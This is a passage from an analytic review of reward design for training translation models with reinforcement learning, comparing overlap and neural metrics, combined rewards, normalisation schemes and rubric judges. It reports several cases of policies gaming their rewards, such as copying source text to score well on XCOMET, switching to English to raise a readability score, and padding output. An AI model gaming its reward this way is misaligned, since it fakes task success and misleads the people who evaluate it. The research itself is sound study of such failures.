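| None | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| CometKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU + CometKiwi | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on BLEU more than doubled the small model's BLEU score, while its XCOMET score fell slightly. From Chinese to English, training on BLEU raised the 7B model's BLEU from 18.23 to 23.56 but lowered CometKiwi from 68.27 to 65.35 and XCOMET from 84.99 to 82.12. Training the 7B model on CometKiwi instead raised both CometKiwi and XCOMET and lowered BLEU in both translation directions.

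The 7B model's English-to-Chinese BLEU score probably fell because the CometKiwi policy had learned some kind of wording that neural metrics overrate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong general-purpose model that was not trained on these references for this experiment, scored 38.63 in BLEU and 78.24 in XCOMET on the same test. The CometKiwi policy scored about one point higher in XCOMET but more than 15 points lower in BLEU. Freer wording can also lower BLEU, but if the policy were just a good translator with its own style, its BLEU score should be closer to Claude's.

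XCOMET is too closely related to CometKiwi to be an independent check, though Feng and colleagues treat it as one. Their headline average is not independent of the reward either, because it combines XCOMET with BLEU and CometKiwi, the two metrics the 7B policy was trained on. That policy averages 62.25, just above GPT-4o at 61.86.

The combined reward produced higher BLEU than the BLEU reward alone for both model sizes and in both translation directions, a result that is harder to attribute to interference. CometKiwi may help because it can score two poor translations differently even when neither shares many word sequences with the reference, which gives the policy a useful signal where BLEU provides little.

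The policies also differed when translating from English to Japanese, a language they had not trained on. The 7B policy trained on CometKiwi scored 71.95 on XCOMET, the one trained on BLEU scored 60.65, and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model scored 63.74. BLEU training may have taught wording habits specific to the Chinese and English references that don't help in Japanese, although XCOMET would also tend to favour the CometKiwi policy.

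Reasoning before translating made almost no difference in these experiments. From Chinese to English, the XCOMET score was 86.17 with reasoning and 86.26 without it. Reasoning made more of a difference for names in Zhou and colleagues' results, perhaps because a model can recall a title by trying several candidates, while ordinary sentences seldom depend on a single fact.

### Adding BLEU to stop the fall

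Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar divergence in *Translation with Thought*, on texts from ten domains, including law, medicine, subtitles and web novels. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 sentence pairs and compared five rewards: BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi, and BLEU combined with each of the two neural metrics. When the reward was a neural metric alone, its score stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. They say the model had started to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Adding BLEU to the reward stopped the fall.

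Ye and colleagues provide only thin evidence that a neural reward can lower BLEU. They show the fall only as a curve, with no final scores, and write in the same figure's caption that translation quality improved under all settings. Both can be true if "quality" means the neural score, but then they are judging quality by the measure they say the policy was exploiting. Feng and colleagues' figures are better evidence.

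Ye and colleagues trained their main models, TwT, with BLEU plus COMET as the reward, and both scores rose during training. But automatic scores did not reliably predict which translations professionals preferred. The 14-billion-parameter TwT model averaged 66.62 across BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi on texts from its training domains, compared with 65.40 for DeepSeek-R1 and 66.23 for DeepSeek-V3. When three professional translators compared outputs for 100 sentences translated between Chinese and English, they preferred DeepSeek-R1 to TwT by 47% to 41%, and DeepSeek-V3 to TwT by 40.5% to 27.5%.

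The gap between TwT and DeepSeek-R1 is too small to show which is better, and the automatic average also covers German. Still, the translators did not confirm TwT's lead over either model in that average. TwT's reward included two of the average's three scores, which may have inflated its result. Even a mixed reward therefore needs to be evaluated with measures that are not part of it.

### A judge from outside

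*TAPO* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards while trying to improve how small models solve maths problems in languages other than English. The policy first translates the problem into English and then solves it. The solution tokens get an advantage based on whether the final answer is right. The translation tokens get an advantage that weights the translation metric at 0.25 and the final answer at 0.75. The metric was chrF++, CometKiwi or XCOMET. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not part of any reward, graded the translations from 0 to 100.

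The table gives the average grades after training. The separate averages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are calculated from its scores for individual languages. German, Spanish, French and Swahili use the Latin script, and the other six languages do not.

| Reward for the translation | Qwen, Latin script | Qwen, other scripts | Llama 3.2 3B, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 68.2 | 66.0 |
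| Correct maths answer only | 68.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| chrF++ | 73.4 | 75.4 | 78.8 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| XCOMET | 39.5 | 75.4 | 77.8 |

With XCOMET as the reward, Qwen learned to copy the source text, the exploit that WALAR's language check was designed to block. Qwen's grade fell from 84.07 to 51.49 for German and from 7.72 to 0.00 for Swahili. But for languages in other scripts, XCOMET worked as well as chrF++. With Llama, XCOMET worked well in every language, including the four where it failed with Qwen.

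The copying probably started with Swahili, the only Latin-script language in Qwen's training set and one Qwen could barely translate. If XCOMET scored copied Swahili above Qwen's own attempts, then copying was the highest-scoring output the policy could find, and the behavior could spread to German, Spanish and French, which use the same script. Llama also trained on Swahili, but its initial grade there was 50.17, so its groups contained real translations that could beat a copy. Qwen's inability to translate can't be the whole explanation, because it was nearly as bad at Telugu, with an initial grade of 17.82, and did not learn to copy there.

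CometKiwi is also a trained metric, but as a reward it did almost as well as chrF++. It gave copied text low scores at WMT25, which may explain this result, although Huang and colleagues used a different version of the metric. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using XCOMET as a reward for this policy than against learned rewards in general.

The maths scores would not have revealed the copying. The policy that copied every Swahili problem solved 45.3% of them, compared with 40.9% for the policy rewarded only for correct answers. It could evidently solve problems from the Swahili text without a translation. The final answer made up three quarters of the translation's advantage, but it couldn't discourage copying when copying did not make the answer wrong.

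### Learned rewards that raised overlap

So far, a neural reward has often lowered an overlap score. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) found the opposite in NLLB-200, Meta's dedicated translation model for about 200 languages. Half of the reward came from CometKiwi and half from LaBSE, a network that converts sentences in many languages into vectors. LaBSE's score is the similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation. Neither scorer uses a reference translation.

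They trained versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters on about 1,000 English sentences. chrF++ rose in all 13 target languages for both versions. The larger version's gains ranged from 0.12 points for Yoruba to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese. Interference is unlikely to explain these gains, since chrF++ was not in the reward and is not a neural metric.

Most of the gains were small, and human raters noticed only the largest. The raters compared 50 pairs of translations for each of four languages without knowing which model had produced each one. For Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained 600-million-parameter model in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, they had no clear preference. Traditional Chinese is also unusual because NLLB-200 often confuses it with Simplified Chinese and mixes the two scripts, so some of its gain may reflect more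 consistent use of the right script.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also trained the smaller model for three passes to imitate human translations of the same sentences. This raised chrF++ more than the learned reward did in ten of the 13 languages. However, the learned reward can be used when a language has no such translations.

The gains also depended on when training stopped. In a longer run of 10,000 steps on news sentences, the smaller model's Arabic score was 0.13 points below its starting level even at the best checkpoint. The Tibetan chrF++ score collapsed to below 2 unless training stopped early. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because late in training all the Tibetan outputs for a sentence had almost the same reward.

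The 0.0001 they had added to the standard deviation as a safeguard gives little protection. Suppose half the outputs in a group score 0.8000 and the other half 0.8002. The standard deviation is 0.0001, and the advantages are $\pm0.0001/0.0002=\pm0.5$, so a difference that is almost certainly meaningless still produces advantages half the usual size.

### Overlap rewards on laws and speech

Overlap rewards can also raise neural scores. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to translate Swiss laws between German, French, Italian and English. The reward was chrF plus points for the right format. COMET and MetricX improved for all three models. COMET rose from 77.05 to 79.47 for Qwen3.5 4B, from 77.99 to 81.52 for Qwen3.5 9B, and from 82.49 to 83.08 for Gemma 3 12B. Imitation training on the same sentences slightly lowered COMET for all three, so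 the benefit didn't come just from seeing legal text.

A legal expert's ratings give reason to doubt that the gains in chrF measure legal quality, but they don't show that chrF gave the policy a useless signal. On 240 translations, chrF had a correlation of only 0.05 with the expert's scores, compared with 0.24 for COMET. The chrF figure combines different sentences and language pairs, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same sentence. A metric can rank those correctly even if its scores for an easy sentence and a hard one aren't comparable.

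Choosing between overlap metrics seems to matter much less than choosing between an overlap metric and a neural one. Dong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize*, compared BLEU and chrF++ as rewards for translating English speech into Arabic, Chinese, German and Japanese. Their policy, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, writes a transcript of the recording and then a translation. A second reward, for an accurate transcript, had half the weight of the translation score. These are the results on validation data from two collections of recordings, CoVoST 2 and FLEURS.

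| Translation reward | CoVoST 2: BLEU | CoVoST 2: chrF++ | FLEURS: BLEU | FLEURS: chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.65 | 40.40 | 25.77 | 36.53 |
| BLEU | 34.64 | 42.89 | 28.53 | 39.19 |
| chrF++ | 34.72 | 43.04 | 28.32 | 39.07 |

Both rewards raised every measure by 2.5 to 3.1 points, and their results never differed by more than 0.21. The chrF++ reward scored slightly higher on both metrics on CoVoST 2, and the BLEU reward did so on FLEURS, so neither had an advantage on its own metric. Dong and colleagues chose chrF++ because it produced transcripts with slightly fewer errors. Including a reference answer alongside the four generated outputs in each group had a larger effect than the choice of reward. Leaving out the reference lowered BLEU by 1.27 points on CoVoST 2 and raised it by 1.27 on FLEURS.

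Dong and colleagues didn't test a learned reward or report a neural metric, so their results can't show whether the policy increased overlap with the reference translations but preserved less of the meaning. Feng and colleagues' BLEU policy may have done this when translating from Chinese to English.

### Why do the results differ?

The table below shows how policies did on a measure that was not in their reward, and where possible one of a different kind.

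| Study and policy | Reward | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Name match | XCOMET | 74.46 → 75.71 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | COMET | Accepted names | 20.19% → 18.94% |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | BLEU | XCOMET, Chinese to English | 84.99 → 82.12 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | CometKiwi | BLEU, English to Chinese | 31.14 → 23.07 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | CometKiwi | BLEU, English to Chinese | 15.90 → 24.32 |
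| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | COMET or CometKiwi | BLEU | fell, no figures |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | chrF++ | Gemini's grade | 67.42 → 74.64 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | CometKiwi | Gemini's grade | 67.42 → 73.87 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | XCOMET | Gemini's grade | 67.42 → 61.04 |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, NLLB-200 1.3B | LaBSE + CometKiwi | chrF++, 13 languages | up 0.12 to 5.03 |
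| An and colleagues, three models | chrF | COMET | up 0.59 to 3.53 |
| Dong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | chrF++ | BLEU, CoVoST 2 | 31.65 → 34.72 |

Whether a reward is learned or deterministic doesn't predict these results well. The results for CometKiwi, a learned reward, include a large fall in BLEU, a large rise in BLEU, and a clear improvement according to an outside judge. Some of the disagreement comes from the tests used. After training on a neural metric, a fall of a few BLEU points is ambiguous, but a rise is clearer evidence of improvement, so the NLLB-200 result is better evidence than any of the XCOMET gains after training on COMET or CometKiwi.

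The effect of a learned reward also depends on how well the policy translates before training. With the same data and test, training on CometKiwi raised BLEU by 8.4 points for Feng and colleagues' 3B model and lowered it by 8.1 for their 7B model. The 3B model was so weak at first that almost any move toward a sensible translation would have added words that matched the reference. The 7B model already produced reasonable translations, so it had less room for easy improvement and was more likely to drift toward translations that CometKiwi scores too highly.

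Garcia-Estrada and colleagues make a similar argument about languages, that gains were largest where NLLB-200 started out weakest, but their own figures don't support it. Excluding Traditional Chinese, the correlation between a language's initial chrF++ score and its gain was +0.67, so languages with higher initial scores tended to gain more. Even that is hard to interpret, because chrF++ scores aren't comparable across languages with different scripts.

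A more likely reason for NLLB-200's steady gains is that training changed it little. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, and they reported the best checkpoint. They may have stopped on the rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues described, before overoptimisation set in. The Tibetan collapse in the longer run fits this explanation. LaBSE would also have given a perfect score to a copy of the source sentence, but NLLB-200 was less likely to produce one because it only translates and receives the target language as a separate input.

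Overlap rewards depend more on how much freedom the text allows the translator. Huang and colleagues' references were the original English versions of short maths problems, which leave little room for different wording. An and colleagues used Swiss laws, which have official versions in several languages and fixed legal terms. They also trained only on sentences for which DeepSeek-R1's translation had an above-median chrF score, which removed many references with unusual wording. In both cases, matching the reference was close to translating correctly. Feng and colleagues' training sentences came from the WMT conference's general test sets and could be translated well in many more ways. The BLEU reward helped the neural scores least in that study.

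## Do combined rewards avoid the faults of each?

Feng and colleagues' sum of BLEU and CometKiwi outperformed the BLEU reward even on BLEU, and Ye and colleagues stopped BLEU from falling by adding it to a neural reward. Combining rewards is meant to prevent exploits, since one that works on one scorer should fail on another, but this depends on how much the scorers' mistakes differ.

In the earlier best-of-16 example, the imperfect scorer picked a translation with an expected quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. If a developer averages the scores from $k$ such imperfect scorers, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is $(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$.

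| Scorers averaged | Correlation between errors | Error variance | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.30 |

Two scorers that make different mistakes are more useful in combination than five that mostly make the same ones. This favours pairing an overlap metric with a neural one over pairing two neural metrics.

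### Adding scores with different spreads

In the table, all the scorers have the same spread, but real scorers rarely do. For example, if a policy writes four translations of a sentence, their overlap scores might vary by 0.10 and their neural scores by 0.02.

| Translation | Overlap | Neural | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage if each score is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.82 | +1.18 | −0.10 |
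| B | 0.47 | 0.83 | +0.59 | +0.53 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.84 | −0.29 | +0.89 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.83 | −1.47 | −1.31 |

The neural scores are much higher than the overlap scores, but only differences within the group affect the advantages. The plain sum ranks the translations in the same order as the overlap scores. Its advantages have a correlation of 0.99 with the overlap scores and −0.52 with the neural scores, so this group pushes the policy away from translations that the neural metric scores highly, even though that metric is half of the reward.

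Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the general rule. In a large group, the correlation between one reward $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ that of the total. For unrelated rewards this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If one of two unrelated rewards has five times the spread of the other, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20.

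A developer can correct for this by multiplying the neural score by five. This works only while the ratio between the spreads stays the same, and that ratio can change as the policy improves or the kind of text varies.

### Normalising each score first

Ichihara and colleagues propose an alternative, MO-GRPO, which computes a separate GRPO advantage for each reward and adds the advantages. Two unrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the total. In the example, C now ranks first, and A drops from first place to slightly below average. A's neural score is only 0.01 below the group's average, so the new ranking is an improvement only if such small differences reflect quality.

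The team tested plain GRPO and MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, on translation from English to Japanese, with BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. Readability varied more than BLEURT within groups. Under plain GRPO, Llama 3.2 3B raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually by writing English, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Under MO-GRPO, readability ended at 0.69 and BLEURT at 0.66. GPT-4o-mini preferred the plain GRPO model to the original in 35.6% of comparisons and the MO-GRPO model to the original in 68.8%.

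The judge's preferences are harder to interpret for Qwen2.5-3B. MO-GRPO left its BLEURT score unchanged and raised readability by only 0.01, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred it to the original 88.8% of the time, so the judge must have been responding to something that neither reward measures. In another test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and variance once, on older data, and kept them fixed. This prevented the exploit almost as well as recalculating them for every group, so the benefit came from bringing the rewards to similar scales.

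*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, then normalises the combined advantages over the whole batch of prompts. This preserves a distinction that GRPO loses. Suppose two outputs are scored on two checks, and the first output fails both. Under GRPO, the second output gets an advantage of +1 whether it passes one check or both. Under GDPO, it gets +1 for passing one and +2 for passing both, before the batch normalisation.

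*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that summing the rewards before normalising gives the same update to outputs in a group that have equal totals, while normalising each reward separately generally does not. For example, in a group of four translations, one might have the right name but the wrong format, two the right format but the wrong name, and one neither. Summing first gives the first three +0.58 each. Normalising first gives +0.73 to the one with the right name and +0.42 to each of the two with the right format, because fewer translations got the name right.

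Normalising each reward separately doesn't break every tie. Suppose three outputs earn 1, 1 and 0 from one reward and 0, 0 and 1 from the other. Under GDPO's formula, the advantages from the first reward are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and those from the second are the exact opposite, so they cancel. Liu, Dong and colleagues give this example but write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. The advantages cancel whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every output.

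GDPO still did better than GRPO in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for correct format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs, probably because the format reward was then too small relative to the correctness reward.

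Normalising doesn't settle which reward should take priority when they conflict. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that normalising implicitly weights them. Giving both rewards equal influence is a poor choice if one scorer is less reliable or less important.

### Gates

When rewards are added together, a high score on one can make up for failure on another. Suppose a quality estimation metric gives 0.95 to an exact copy of the source and 0.70 to a fair translation, and the developer adds 0.2 for writing in the right language. The copy gets 0.95 and the translation 0.90, so training favours the copy. If the language check instead multiplies the quality score by 0 or 1, the copy gets 0 and the translation keeps its 0.70.

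A large enough penalty has the same effect within a sum. Liu and colleagues' WALAR reward gives −25 for output in the wrong language, which equals the worst score any other output could get. Ichihara and colleagues also tried a large penalty when training Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Chinese, with BLEURT and another readability score as rewards. The original model's output was not in Chinese 14.7% of the time.

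| Training | Not in Chinese, no penalty | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Preferred to original, no penalty | Preferred to original, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was again the judge. The penalty and normalising each worked alone, and normalising made little further difference once the penalty was added. But a developer has to know about an exploit to write a penalty for it, whereas normalising helped before anyone had identified the wrong-language outputs.

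A gate hides every difference between outputs that fail. An excellent translation in the wrong format and a string of nonsense both get zero. If each output has a 10% chance of passing, all eight outputs in a group fail 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), and the policy then learns nothing from that prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a measure of how often such ties occur. If exactly one output passes, it gets the same large advantage however good its translation is. Gates therefore work best when the policy already passes them fairly often, which developers can arrange by first training it to imitate correctly formatted examples.

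A gate can also give one reward priority over another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.1% under GDPO, while the share of overlong responses fell from 85.6% to 0.2%. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed that share. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy rose to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses to 12.3%. A translation system could likewise reward fluency only when the names are right, though these experiments covered only tools, maths and code.

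### TranslateGemma's five rewards

Google combined five rewards to train TranslateGemma, a set of translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google started with its general-purpose Gemma 3 models, trained them to imitate translations, mostly from Gemini, and then trained them on the combined reward.

| Reward | Type | What it scores |
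|---|---|---|
| MetricX | learned | whole text |
| AutoMQM | learned | individual errors, marked in the text |
| chrF, times two | deterministic | whole text, against a reference |
| Naturalness judge | learned | phrases a native speaker would not write |
| General reward model | learned | whole text, for many kinds of task |

AutoMQM is a Gemma model that Google trained on professional translators' error annotations. The naturalness judge is the model the policy started from, instructed to mark unnatural phrases, so it may miss the ones the policy tends to produce.

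Google doubled chrF to bring it to about the same scale as the other rewards. That doesn't guarantee equal influence, which depends on how much each score varies within a group, and the report doesn't give those figures. chrF also isn't fully independent of MetricX. For many of the references, Gemini generated 128 translations of each source text and MetricX was used to select the best, so chrF partly rewards similarity to translations that MetricX already rated highly.

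The two scorers that mark parts of the text allow more precise training. Standard GRPO reinforces a bad phrase along with the good sentence around it, but TranslateGemma's training adds a separate advantage for the marked tokens. If the whole-text rewards give a translation +0.8 and the naturalness judge gives −1.0 to each token of an awkward two-token phrase, those two tokens each get −0.2 and the rest keep +0.8. The algorithm then normalises these values over the batch.

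On WMT24++, which covers 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's MetricX error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and its COMET score rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Both smaller models improved more on each metric. MetricX was part of the reward, so COMET is better evidence, although it is also a neural metric.

Professional translators then marked errors in translations for ten language pairs from WMT25. The scores are weighted error points, so lower is better.

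| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English to Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English to Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
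| Czech to German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The large model improved in seven language pairs, stayed about the same in the two pairs into German, and got worse from Japanese to English. These results are much better evidence that Google's training as a whole improved translation than the automatic scores are.

The 12-billion-parameter model's results show how misleading those scores can be. On WMT24++ it beat the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma on both MetricX (3.60 against 4.04) and COMET (83.5 against 83.1), which the report presents as a gain in efficiency. But the translators found more errors in its translations than in the larger model's in seven of the ten pairs, fewer in two and the same number in one. The two tests used different texts and languages, which may explain some of the reversal. Metric interference is a likely cause of the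 rest, despite the use of five rewards.

The decline in translations from Japanese came from mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. Japanese names written in Chinese characters often have several possible readings, and four of the five rewards had no reference that could show which was right. chrF used a reference, but a name is usually a small part of a text, so a mistake in it lowers the score only slightly. Zhou and colleagues' COMET policy also became slightly worse at names. A name check would address this error directly, but Google didn't use one.

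Imitation training, rather than the rewards, could have caused the errors in names and much of the improvement elsewhere. The report doesn't evaluate the models between imitation training and reinforcement learning, and it doesn't test the effect of removing any of the five rewards.

### Rewarding varied vocabulary in literary translation

A mixture can also include a quality that ordinary metrics ignore. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, wanted translations of books with a richer vocabulary. They trained Qwen3-14B to translate between English and Turkish and between English and German, first by imitation and then with this reward:

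$$R = 0.3\,\text{BLEU}+0.4\,\text{COMET}+0.2\,D+0.1\,L$$

In the main version, the diversity reward $D$ is 1 minus Self-BLEU, which is the average BLEU between a translation and the others in its group. Another version rewards each translation for the new word pairs it adds to the group.

In early experiments the policy exploited $D$ by writing longer translations, which contain more distinct phrases. The team therefore added the length term, $L=-|\ln(l/l_{\text{ref}})|$, with a floor of −2. It penalises translations equally for being double or half the length of the reference. After weighting, doubling the length lowers the reward by about 0.07, which would cancel the gain from lowering Self-BLEU by 0.35.

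When the policy trained on BLEU, COMET and the length term, without $D$, both metrics rose in all four translation directions. From Turkish to English, BLEU rose from 18.72 to 21.23 and COMET from 0.771 to 0.805. The mixture therefore avoided the large falls in BLEU that occurred when Feng and colleagues trained their 7B model on a neural metric alone, though both BLEU and COMET were part of the reward.

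The effect of the diversity reward is less certain. The table reports MTLD, the average length of stretches of text in which the proportion of distinct words stays above a set level. The ratios are the weights of BLEU, COMET and length in two control runs.

| Direction | Imitation only | No diversity, 4:5:1 | No diversity, 3:4:1 | With Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 96.3 | 133.1 | 128.4 | 145.2 |
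| German to English | 91.6 | 111.4 | 113.7 | 127.1 |
| English to German | 142.5 | 199.2 | 172.8 | 193.3 |
| English to Turkish | 166.8 | 201.8 | 915.7 | 1,086.3 |

GRPO removes the overall scale of a reward, so the two controls had nearly the same training signal. Their results for English to Turkish were still 201.8 and 915.7, a much larger gap than the one Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör attribute to the diversity reward. For English to German, one control beat the version with Self-BLEU. Each result comes from a single run, so the gains in those two directions could be due to chance. Translations into English, however, were more varied with Self-BLEU than in either control.

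The diversity reward lowered BLEU by 0.5 to 1.2 points compared with the 3:4:1 control and left COMET almost unchanged. Some loss of BLEU is expected, since translations that match the same reference also resemble one another. When the researchers tripled the diversity weight to 0.6 for English to Turkish and reduced the weights of BLEU and COMET, the BLEU score fell to 3.34, below the untrained model's 7.17. No human readers judged these translations, so it is unknown whether the extra variety makes the books better to read.

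### Hunyuan-MT

The Chinese company Tencent built Shy-hunyuan-MT, the WMT25 system that did far better in the automatic ranking than with human raters. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes four rewards for its 7-billion-parameter translation model. Two of them, from XCOMET-XXL and from DeepSeek-V3 used as an LLM judge, score overall quality. Because XCOMET may give too little weight to specialised terms, a third reward uses a word aligner to extract key terms and is higher when the policy's terms match those in the reference. The fourth is a penalty to counter the repetitive text that the policy produced late in training.

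The combined reward did not prevent metric interference. The table compares Hunyuan-MT-7B with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward did not include CometKiwi, but Tencent had used it to select training data.

| Test | Measure | Hunyuan-MT-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24++ | XCOMET-XXL | 0.859 | 0.825 |
| WMT24++ | CometKiwi | 0.806 | 0.788 |
| Mandarin and minority languages | XCOMET-XXL | 0.608 | 0.581 |
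| Mandarin and minority languages | CometKiwi | 0.416 | 0.542 |
| Chinese and English | Human rating, 0 to 4 | 3.189 | 3.223 |

The report claims a clear lead over Gemini in the minority languages (Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur and Kazakh), but the model has that lead only on XCOMET, the metric used in training. It is far behind on CometKiwi. Both metrics may be unreliable for these languages, so the scores can't show which system is better. The human ratings cover only Chinese and English. The model does well there for its size, but the ratings don't confirm its lead on WMT24++.

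Tencent gives no weights for the four rewards and tests none of them separately. For the successor model, described in *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), it replaces the single overall score with an LLM's separate scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness. This gives more detail, but the same LLM assigns all of these scores, so their errors are probably correlated.

### Which faults did combining fix?

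The best-supported fixes are for faults that are easy to detect once known. Controlled experiments show that a language check can stop wrong-language output and that word alignment can limit added content. The evidence for length and repetition penalties is weaker because the developers describe the problems that led to them but publish no comparison without them. Adding BLEU to a neural reward can keep BLEU scores from falling, which is useful but doesn't prove that the translations are better.

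Combining rewards has not been shown to fix errors that every scorer in the mixture tends to miss, such as TranslateGemma's errors in names. None of these studies asked people to compare a policy trained on a mixture with one trained on the mixture's best single reward, so the human ratings show that some systems with mixed rewards translate well, but not how much the mixing contributed.

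## How is text rewarded when there is no reference answer?

Most of the mixtures in the previous section included a metric that compares the output with a reference. Open questions, advice and fiction often have no reference, so developers rely on an LLM judge. Because a single grade doesn't show why the judge gave it, researchers have tried to split the judgement into smaller parts that are easier to check.

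### Marking against a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025), a language model writes a separate rubric for each training prompt. It receives the question and a reference answer and lists weighted criteria in four categories. Essential criteria cover facts whose omission makes the answer invalid, important ones cover key reasoning, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes. The reference answer is only guidance for writing the rubric, and some later methods generate the rubric from the prompt alone.

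During training, an LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the decisions as follows, with $g_k=1$ if the judge says that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a letter returning a broken kettle. The rubric gives 5 points for describing the fault, 5 for requesting a refund and 3 for including the order number. It also gives insulting the shop a weight of −4, so a response gets 4 points if it contains no insult. A polite letter that lacks only the order number scores $(5+5+4)/17\approx0.82$. A blank page scores $4/17\approx0.24$.

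Splitting the judgement into yes-or-no items doesn't make it deterministic, because a trained model still decides each item before a program adds up the weights. Of these four criteria, a string match could check only the order number. Splitting the judgement does let a developer see which criteria the judge accepted and compare those decisions with a person's.

### Does splitting the judgement help?

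*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used instructions that a program can also check, in order to measure a judge's errors. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight, and a judge answered them one at a time. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of questions answered yes. If the prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that breaks one of these three rules gets 2/3 instead of zero.

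As with combined scorers, averaging several verdicts reduces random error, but less so when the errors are correlated. The average of $K$ independent verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$, so asking eight questions instead of one lowers the limit from 0.25 to about 0.03. Partial credit also introduces a bias, because a response that fails one of eight requirements gets 0.875 even though the user may consider it a failure.

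When GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, judged whole responses, it accepted only 48% of those that met every requirement. When it judged each requirement separately, it accepted 87% of those that were met. It improved much less at catching failures, rejecting 66% of faulty responses and 72% of unmet requirements. Some of its apparent mistakes were reasonable. Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for two science fiction books, which a model might answer with *1984* and *Brave New World*. A judge might reject these books as political fiction, but the program only counts the list items and checks the closing phrase.

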